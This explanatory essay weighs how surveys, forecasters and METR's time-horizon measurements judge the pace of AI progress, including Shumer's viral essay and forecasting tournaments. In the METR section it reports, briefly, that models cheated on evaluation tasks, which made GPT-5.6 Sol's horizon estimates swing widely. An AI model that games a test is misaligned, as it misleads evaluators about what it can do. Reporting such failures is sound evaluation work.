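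Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults between September 17 and 24. The implied growth rate barely changed, from 5.4% to 5.6%, while the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%. Chance alone would not usually produce a five-point change in samples this large, but this answer changed the most out of many, and the largest of many changes tends to overstate any real shift. The public may have become more confident in AI over those few weeks, or a somewhat different mix of panel members may have responded. Either way, the 39% is uncertain by several points, and the gap between US adults and the company's staff is ten times that size.

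### Specialists who worry less about jobs

A 2024 Pew Research Center survey, published in April 2025, compared the views of more than 5,000 US adults with those of a broader group of specialists, about 1,000 AI experts drawn from the authors and speakers at AI conferences. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For the economy the figures were 69% and 21%, and for medical care 84% and 44%. Three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, while 43% of the public expected it to harm them. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the results in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

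Most of these figures measure approval of AI, though they are often cited as proof that the public underrates it. A person can expect AI to become extremely capable and dread it for that reason. In fact, 36% of the public thought AI was a bigger deal than people were making it out to be, and only 21% thought it was a smaller one. The closest figures to a forecast of capability are the shares who thought AI very likely to make people more productive, which were 74% of experts and 17% of the public. Even these are easily confused with approval, and the interview's summary also describes them as the shares who see "a positive impact".

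Pew found that 64% of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts it surveyed. Anthropic's staff, however, expect more unemployment than the public does. The two groups of specialists may differ partly because Pew's experts answered before AI agents could do much useful work. The rest of the difference probably comes from who the experts were, since a university researcher who presents at conferences has less reason than an Anthropic engineer to think that AI will soon do most of the job.

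The result for Pew's experts depends on the group's mix of men and women. Wiblin reports that 63% of the men expected a positive future with AI, compared with 36% of the women. A panel with equal numbers of each would have come out at about 50%.

### Asking for a growth rate directly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked five groups for their own growth forecasts, which Anthropic had derived from a model. The groups were economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers at think tanks, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and the general public. The median forecast in every group was about 2.5% growth a year, half a percentage point above the usual official and private medium-term projections.

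The gap between insiders and the public disappears on this question. The public's median is less than half the 5.4% that Anthropic's model gives for it, and the AI employees' median is about a seventh of the 17.1% for Anthropic's staff. A direct forecast lets people allow for regulation, slow adoption and anything else a model might leave out, but someone with little idea of how fast the economy grows may just repeat a number from the news. Anthropic's method relies on things people know better, such as their own work, but any flaw in the model affects the result. The 5.4% is best understood as what the public's beliefs would imply if Anthropic's model of the economy were right.

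The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to AI making moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues had given everyone three scenarios for what AI could do by then, and an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as a person. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or even days.

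Even if the rapid scenario came true, economists predicted growth of only 3.5%. The specialists as a whole expected about 4%, and thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. Their reasons for caution included how long earlier general-purpose technologies took to change the economy, an ageing population and possible infrastructure shortages.

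Karger and colleagues then separated disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects, and found that most of the specialists' disagreement about the long run was about the economic effects. For example, two economists might agree that growth would be 2% with slow progress and 6% with rapid progress, but disagree about the technology because one thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the other does. If they instead give rapid progress the same odds, but one expects it to bring growth of 3% and the other 12%, they disagree about economics.

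Sacher and colleagues came close to the opposite conclusion, that their two groups differ mainly over AI itself. Both findings can be true because Karger and colleagues studied why individual specialists disagree about outcomes as far off as 2050, while the Anthropic survey compared two group averages for 2030. Karger and colleagues also found more disagreement within groups than between them, so a person's profession was a poor guide to their forecast.

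This study has weaknesses too. It included only 27 AI employees, 24 policy researchers and 38 superforecasters, plus 401 members of the public. The team looked for AI employees using lists of about 2,200 names, including duplicates, so the 27 who took part may be quite unusual. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends heavily on reducing risks from AI, paid for the research. The forecasts date from early 2026 or before, and some participants might well give higher numbers now.

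Economists and the public made similar forecasts but differed on policy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public favoured all three.

### When the public expected more than researchers did

In earlier surveys, by contrast, the US public expected advanced AI sooner than machine learning researchers did. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults in June 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person can. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the method of a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, they found that the public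 gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2026, while the researchers had given it the same chance by 2061.

Part of that 35-year difference comes from the wording. The researchers' question was about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a harder standard than doing almost all tasks better than an average person. But the wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

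Guessing may explain some of the remaining gap between the public and specialists. People who have no idea how likely something is often answer near 50%. Suppose half of the public guesses and averages 50%, while the other half agrees with the specialists. The public's average will be 30% if specialists put the chance of an event at 10%, and 70% if they put it at 90%. The public will seem to expect the event more than specialists do in the first case and less in the second, even though its knowledge is the same in both. The researchers of 2016 thought high-level machine intelligence was unlikely within a decade, so uninformed answers would have raised the public's average above theirs.

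The same explanation doesn't fully work for 2026. If some Americans guessed at even odds and the rest agreed with Anthropic's staff, at least half would have expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 39% did. Many Americans must have thought this unlikely or tended to guess later dates.

The specialists in the comparison also changed. The 2016 survey covered researchers from across machine learning, many of them academics working on narrow problems. Anthropic's employees build frontier models, use them all day, and chose to join a company whose founders already thought very powerful AI might be close. Asking the Nobel question of conference authors like those in Pew's survey, and of staff at other AI companies, would show how much of the 91% is specific to Anthropic.

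## The viral essay of February 2026 and whether its claims hold

Six months before Anthropic polled its staff, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer argued in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) that people outside the industry were badly underestimating AI. He warned that it would upend their working lives much as Covid had upended everything else. Fortune published this version on February 11, shortened from a longer one on Shumer's website. The essay has reportedly had more than 80 million views (Wikipedia, *Something Big Is Happening*).

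Shumer begins by recalling February 2020, when a few people were talking about a distant virus, about three weeks before the world changed. He thinks AI is now in the same "this seems overblown" phase. Most of his evidence comes from his own job. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished software that the AI has already tested by clicking through it. He expects lawyers, accountants, doctors and writers to have the same experience within one to five years, and thinks no work done on a computer is safe in the medium term. He advises readers to pay $20 a month for the best model, spend an hour a day giving it real work, build up savings and stop assuming that professional careers will be there for their children.

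Shumer's essay assumes that people judge AI by old free products, fail to see how fast it is improving and aren't worried enough to prepare. The evidence supports some of these assumptions better than others.

### What free users could see

Shumer's claim that the free version of AI tools is "over a year behind" the paid one was too strong for written chat. OpenAI opened GPT-5 to free users at its launch in August 2025, though only for a few messages at a time before a weaker model took over. A free user in February 2026 could therefore use a model about six months old. Shumer was right that most people don't pay. The Information reported that about 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users had a subscription in mid-2025.

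The claim fits voice much better. Willison (2026) noted in April that ChatGPT's voice mode reported a knowledge cutoff of April 2024 and ran on a model from the GPT-4o era. It was among the weakest AIs, although people would naturally expect the one they can talk with to be the smartest.

Willison was responding to a post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, about two groups of people who talk past each other. Both groups accurately describe what they have seen. One group tried free ChatGPT sometime the year before and now laughs at videos of voice mode failing simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash. The other pays for the best coding agents, uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, and watches them finish work that would have taken a person days or weeks.

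Karpathy also says, less helpfully for Shumer's argument, that even someone who pays $200 a month will see much less progress if they use AI mainly for search, writing or advice. AI developers have made many of their recent gains with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A computer can easily check whether a program passes its tests, but it's harder to check whether an essay is good. Programming also brings in more money from business customers, so AI developers put more effort into it.

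Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports this account. It found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check. A teacher or social worker with a $20 subscription might therefore not see the improvement Shumer saw.

In the August 2026 survey, the public and insiders largely agreed about what AI can do today, which suggests that people's use of old free versions explains little of the disagreement about 2030. If outdated products were the main cause of the public's low expectations, the public should also rate today's AI lower than insiders do. However, the survey came six months after the essay, and its list of eight tasks was probably too coarse to distinguish a chatbot that writes a short program from an agent that rebuilds a whole code base.

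### Why people underestimate fast growth

The comparison with Covid draws on exponential growth bias, a well-established finding in psychology that people tend to underestimate how large a steadily multiplying quantity will become. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) by showing people a series of numbers or a graph and asking them to continue it by intuition. One series was a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index would reach about 22,000. In tasks like this, two-thirds of participants often gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

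Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found a related error in a national survey of American households, in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009). Respondents imagined buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, then guessed the total they would repay and the interest rate this implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may answer 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the loan each month and on average owes only a little over half of it. Nearly everyone guessed too low, and households with a larger error borrowed more and saved less. This is weaker evidence about AI than the pollution index, because forgetting that a debt shrinks is not quite the same mistake as failing to picture growth.

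The third experiment concerned the event that Shumer invokes. In late March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies in the United States, published as *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020). Participants in the first study saw the growth in infections as roughly linear. Confirmed cases were then doubling about every three days, a rate that multiplies them by 32 in 15 days. Someone who adds the starting number once every three days gets only a sixfold increase. In the other two studies, telling people to avoid this error raised their estimates, and with them their support for social distancing.

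Instruction worked in 2020 but failed in 1975, and the way growth is described may matter more than a general explanation of it. In *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (2020), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found a much smaller bias among people given a doubling time than among those given a growth rate. Growth of 26% a day is about the same as doubling every three days. It is easy to count five doublings in 15 days, but few people can work out in their heads what 26% a day comes to over the same period.

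None of these experiments asked about AI, and applying them to AI requires an extra assumption. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants were shown a series of numbers, but most people have never seen one for AI progress. They may expect little change because they don't know the trend, rather than because they extrapolated it badly.

### How METR's time horizon works

The best-known candidate for such a series comes from the evaluation group METR. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes a kind of average (the geometric mean) of their times when they succeed. AI agents then attempt each task about six times, and a program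 scores the results. For each model, METR fits the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects how able the model is, and β sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes, meaning that it has a 50% chance of completing a task of that length. If each doubling of a task's length halved the odds of success, GPT-4 would have a 33% chance on an eight-minute task and a 20% chance on a sixteen-minute one. Its chance of success would reach 80% only on tasks of about one minute or less.

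A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who already knows the code may need much less time.

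METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

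These numbers support Shumer's account of programming, but not one of his boldest predictions, that if AI "kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. If a model completes a task half the time, and the odds of success again double whenever the horizon does, a doubling time of 3.6 months would raise the success rate to about 76% after six months. Reaching 98% would take about 20 months.

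### What the chart leaves out

METR's older set of 228 tasks had become too easy by the spring of 2026. Only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. Cheating made the problem worse. In June, METR reported a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The November update added much longer tasks, but its title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

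Equal steps on the chart don't always represent equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

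Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), also barely changed the estimated growth rate. It accounted for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow.

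Marcus raised a more serious objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*, where he complained that people on social media had applied a result about software to tasks in general. METR's own staff have similar concerns. Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as telling MIT Technology Review that "people are reading too much into the graph". METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

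Real work is also messier than a test with an automatic score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original paper, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. The trend implied that in September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and his estimate from Google's data was about nine minutes.

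Naam considers the objection that part of the gap may come from requests no one could have completed. Suppose 10% of real requests are impossible because the instructions are wrong or a file is missing. To reach 80% overall, a model must then succeed at 89% of the others. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, its 80% horizon falls by half. If 19% are impossible, it must succeed at nearly 99% of the others, and its horizon falls by a factor of 20. The 80% horizon on real work is therefore very sensitive to the share of impossible requests. Naam also had to infer METR's figures from Epoch AI's index of capabilities, because METR hadn't measured all the models. The exact ratio is not very reliable, but only a large error could account for the whole gap.

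Two tests from November 2026 support the same conclusion without relying on that conversion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for its employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

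Shumer wrote that one February model had something that felt "like judgment. Like taste." He may well have felt that while building apps, but when specialists assessed stronger models on research work nine months later, the models' judgment still fell short. The time horizon is good evidence of very rapid progress on software tasks that a computer can check, but much weaker evidence for Shumer's timetable for law or medicine.

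### Five years at slightly different speeds

Even someone who accepts the chart completely has to choose a growth rate. If a quantity doubles every d months, then over five years it grows by a factor of

2^(60 / d)

The table applies this to a horizon that starts at one working week of 40 hours, with 2,000 hours in a working year.

| Assumption | Growth over five years | Horizon after five years |
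| --- | --- | --- |
| Add one working week every seven months | under 10-fold | about 10 weeks |
| Double every seven months | about 380-fold | about 8 years |
| Double every 196 days | about 640-fold | about 13 years |
| Double every four months | about 33,000-fold | about 650 years |
| Double every 3.6 months | about 104,000-fold | about 2,100 years |

The top row shows what a person with strong exponential growth bias would expect. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that person's answer is about 40 times too low, while a specialist who knows the mathematics perfectly but assumes a four-month doubling time will be about 86 times too high. The layperson's error is by far the larger only if the four-month rate is right.

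Rounding the doubling time can change a projection a lot. METR describes 196 days as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. Over five years, a seven-month doubling time gives 380-fold growth, while 196 days gives 640-fold. Shortening a four-month doubling time by 10%, about the most that any of ErnestScribbler's variations changed METR's estimate, triples the projected growth over the same period.

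The longer version of Shumer's essay used METR's chart and gave a doubling time of roughly four to seven months, according to Velikov, in *Something Big Is Happening*. Over five years, that seemingly narrow range spans growth from 380-fold to 33,000-fold. People who work with these data every day also misjudge the rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra found by early March that her January forecast was much too low.

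None of the rows is a forecast. Nobody could time a person on a task that takes 650 years, and growth in computing power may slow before 2031. People who understand exponential growth can avoid assuming that a trend is linear, but they can't tell from that alone which curve it will follow.

### A public that was already worried

Polls show that many Americans are worried about AI, so Shumer was wrong if he thought people were calm about it. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in all five (*No matter how you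 ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026).

Many Americans were worried about AI before the essay appeared. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% of US adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. The essay may still have frightened some of its readers, and polls from the autumn can't show what people thought in February.

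In its 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Shumer wrote for Americans, who were less likely to need a warning because they were among the more nervous.

A narrower version of Shumer's claim could still be true. He mostly complains that people aren't using AI seriously or preparing for its effect on their own jobs, and his example is a lawyer friend who keeps finding reasons not to try it. A person can fear for humanity's survival, tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still expect their own job to stay much the same. People can also call themselves "somewhat concerned" without doing anything about it. These polls measure attitudes to AI in general, so they rule out widespread indifference, but many people could still be unprepared.

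### The Covid analogy and the author's interest

Covid spread far faster than AI is improving. Over the three weeks Shumer describes, a quantity that doubles every three days multiplies by 128, while a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 14%. The analogy reminds readers that people can dismiss exponential growth until it reaches them, but it suggests a deadline of weeks, when Shumer's own forecast is one to five years.

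Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that a virus spreads whatever institutions do, while markets, regulation, purchasing rules and liability all affect how quickly people adopt AI. This is a good argument against the comparison, but it is a little unfair to the rest of the essay. Shumer says that regulation, liability and institutional inertia will slow adoption in some industries, and that the effects will take time to spread through the economy. But he treats these obstacles as delays, while Pavón thinks they are central to what will happen.

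Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, object that Shumer's essay was bound to cause fear, whatever he intended, because it opens with a pandemic that killed millions. Shumer later said he hadn't meant to scare anyone. Chilson and Frazier worry that frightened voters will push legislators to restrict a technology that gives ordinary people abilities only experts used to have. They have commitments of their own, since both hold posts at the Abundance Institute and their article calls for laws that limit government restrictions on computing.

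Shumer has a commercial interest in people taking AI seriously. He runs OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant, and says he invests in the field. In the essay, he also tells readers to follow him on X for advice about which model to use. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked the essay claim by claim and found almost nothing false, but thought it read like a pitch and left out context that would have weakened its claims.

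Shumer's choice of example, building a new app, may mislead readers more than any conflict of interest. A new app has no old code to keep working and no regulator to satisfy, and Shumer decides for himself when the result is good enough. A programmer who maintains a bank's payment system has none of those advantages, and a doctor's or lawyer's work is even less like Shumer's. His experience was probably real, but it came from work that suits AI unusually well.

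Shumer and his critics give similar practical advice. He told CNBC that his "core message" was that people in the workforce should start using AI and experimenting with it. Chilson and Frazier also want more Americans to use AI, but they want less talk of pandemics.

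## How forecasters underestimated AI progress after 2022

Most of Shumer's predictions are too vague to score, and it is too early to score the rest. Forecasting tournaments instead ask for the probability of precisely defined events, some of which can be checked within a few years. In 2022, participants in one tournament gave low odds to several things that AI had done by 2025.

### The tournament of 2022

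The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The tournament had four stages and offered incentives for accurate predictions and for explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate. Participants submitted their final forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT was released.

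The questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had put on what AI actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
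| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark figures are probably the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If so, good forecasters should average about 50% on such questions, because actual scores would exceed their expectations about half the time. Both groups averaged far below 50%, and the superforecasters were much lower than the experts.

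The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts had been 0.32 million and 0.60 million tonnes, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

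Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. The typical person in that sample scored about as well as a tournament participant near the bottom 3%.

### Scoring a probability

The standard measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast of the wrong outcome scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For the superforecasters' 2.3% on the Mathematical Olympiad, the score is

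(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

The experts' 8.6% scores about 0.84, which is nearly as bad.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes an event has probability q but reports p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the reported probability, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. A person who believes the chance is 10% expects a score of 0.09 from reporting 10%, 0.10 from reporting 0%, and 0.25 from reporting 50%.

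Average scores are comparable only when forecasters answered the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives superforecasters a score of 0.081 on one set, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives 0.146 for their pooled forecasts on another, but the second set may have been harder.

A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since an event with a 2.3% chance still happens about once in 43 tries. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, but they weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models was behind all four.

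### What the misses suggest about method

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

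Superforecasters earned their name mostly on geopolitical questions, such as coups and treaties, where it usually helps to ask how often something has happened before and adjust only slightly. This method works badly for a quantity that multiplies every year, because it will soon reach a level it has never reached before. However, the tournament doesn't prove that extending the trend would have worked for AI, since that rule won across all 38 questions, most of which weren't about AI.

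The participants seem to have treated progress in AI and progress in climate technology too much alike. A single laboratory can raise the record on a benchmark with one new model, while cheap hydrogen requires factories, customers and a lot of inexpensive electricity. This explanation is more plausible than simple pessimism about technology, which the climate results count against.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated scores on MATH and similar benchmarks. By the second year the AI experts had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website.

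In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about catastrophic risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so accuracy didn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is a weak reason to lean towards their figure.

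### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute began collecting such forecasts regularly through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public.

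Most members of the public sample had been especially engaged participants in earlier long research projects, and members spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey. Murphy and colleagues recruited extra Republicans over 50 and people whose education had ended with high school, then weighted the answers to match the US population. Weighting can't correct for the members' unusual interest in forecasting, so the panel may understate how far ordinary Americans differ from experts.

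The experts who responded also differed from those invited. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members worry a good deal about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI companies were less than half as common among respondents as among those invited. Weighting the responses to correct for this barely changed the results.

On most questions the public expected slower progress than the experts. For 2030, the median expert thought AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and would assist with 18% of US working hours. The public's medians were 50% and 10%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. The four kinds of expert hardly differed, but individual experts differed a great deal. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each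 expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

The experts' forecasts soon proved too low again. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very difficult programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards. The jump is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

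The Forecasting Research Institute published the next update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), in June. One question was about METR's time horizon, this time for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the public three hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

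The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implied a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025 but much slower than the recent pace. Even at the 2019 to 2025 rate, a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 would reach eight hours by about February 2027. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. Most participants must therefore have expected the trend to slow, or not used it in their forecasts.

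The same survey asked about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. Respondents forecast whether and when a majority of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, assuming it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave a date of 2047.

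News reports tend to leave out that the experts' median date of 2050 assumes AGI arrives this century. The experts gave a 20% chance that it won't, so the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not must be later than 2050. Under the same assumption, the median expert put the 75% point at 2065, so a rough interpolation gives an overall median in the late 2050s. This is much later than the dates in Anthropic's staff survey, although the definition of AGI is demanding, since a single occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it.

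Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040 more than experts or the public did. On LEAP's scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

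### Two famous problems in one autumn

One LEAP question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made between August 18 and September 15 of that year by 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. They estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the other six. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

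AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems within 15 months. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026)). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians had directed 10,000 AI agents. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. Both proofs were written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

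Whether the panel's forecasts count as wrong depends partly on how a solution must be confirmed. Murphy and colleagues' question required "credible reports" from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution had been found. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the LEAP paper, took that to mean the institute's formal acceptance, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland therefore gives only a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

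The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from December 4, calls the Riemann announcement a moment "of enormous historic significance". It also defends an "unhurried" evaluation and says that human understanding of the proof will take hard work. On a loose reading of LEAP's rule, that statement may be enough. On Mayland's reading, the answer for 2027 will be no. The Brier scores show how much hangs on it:

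| Forecast | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median expert, 10% by 2027 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, 2% by 2027 | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Median expert, 20% by 2030 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% by 2030 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

A low figure for 2027 is thus poor evidence that someone underestimated AI. The 20% for 2030 is better evidence, because even the strict rule left room for a proof published as late as 2028. (It could still resolve as no. The institute took more than seven years to award the one prize it has given.)

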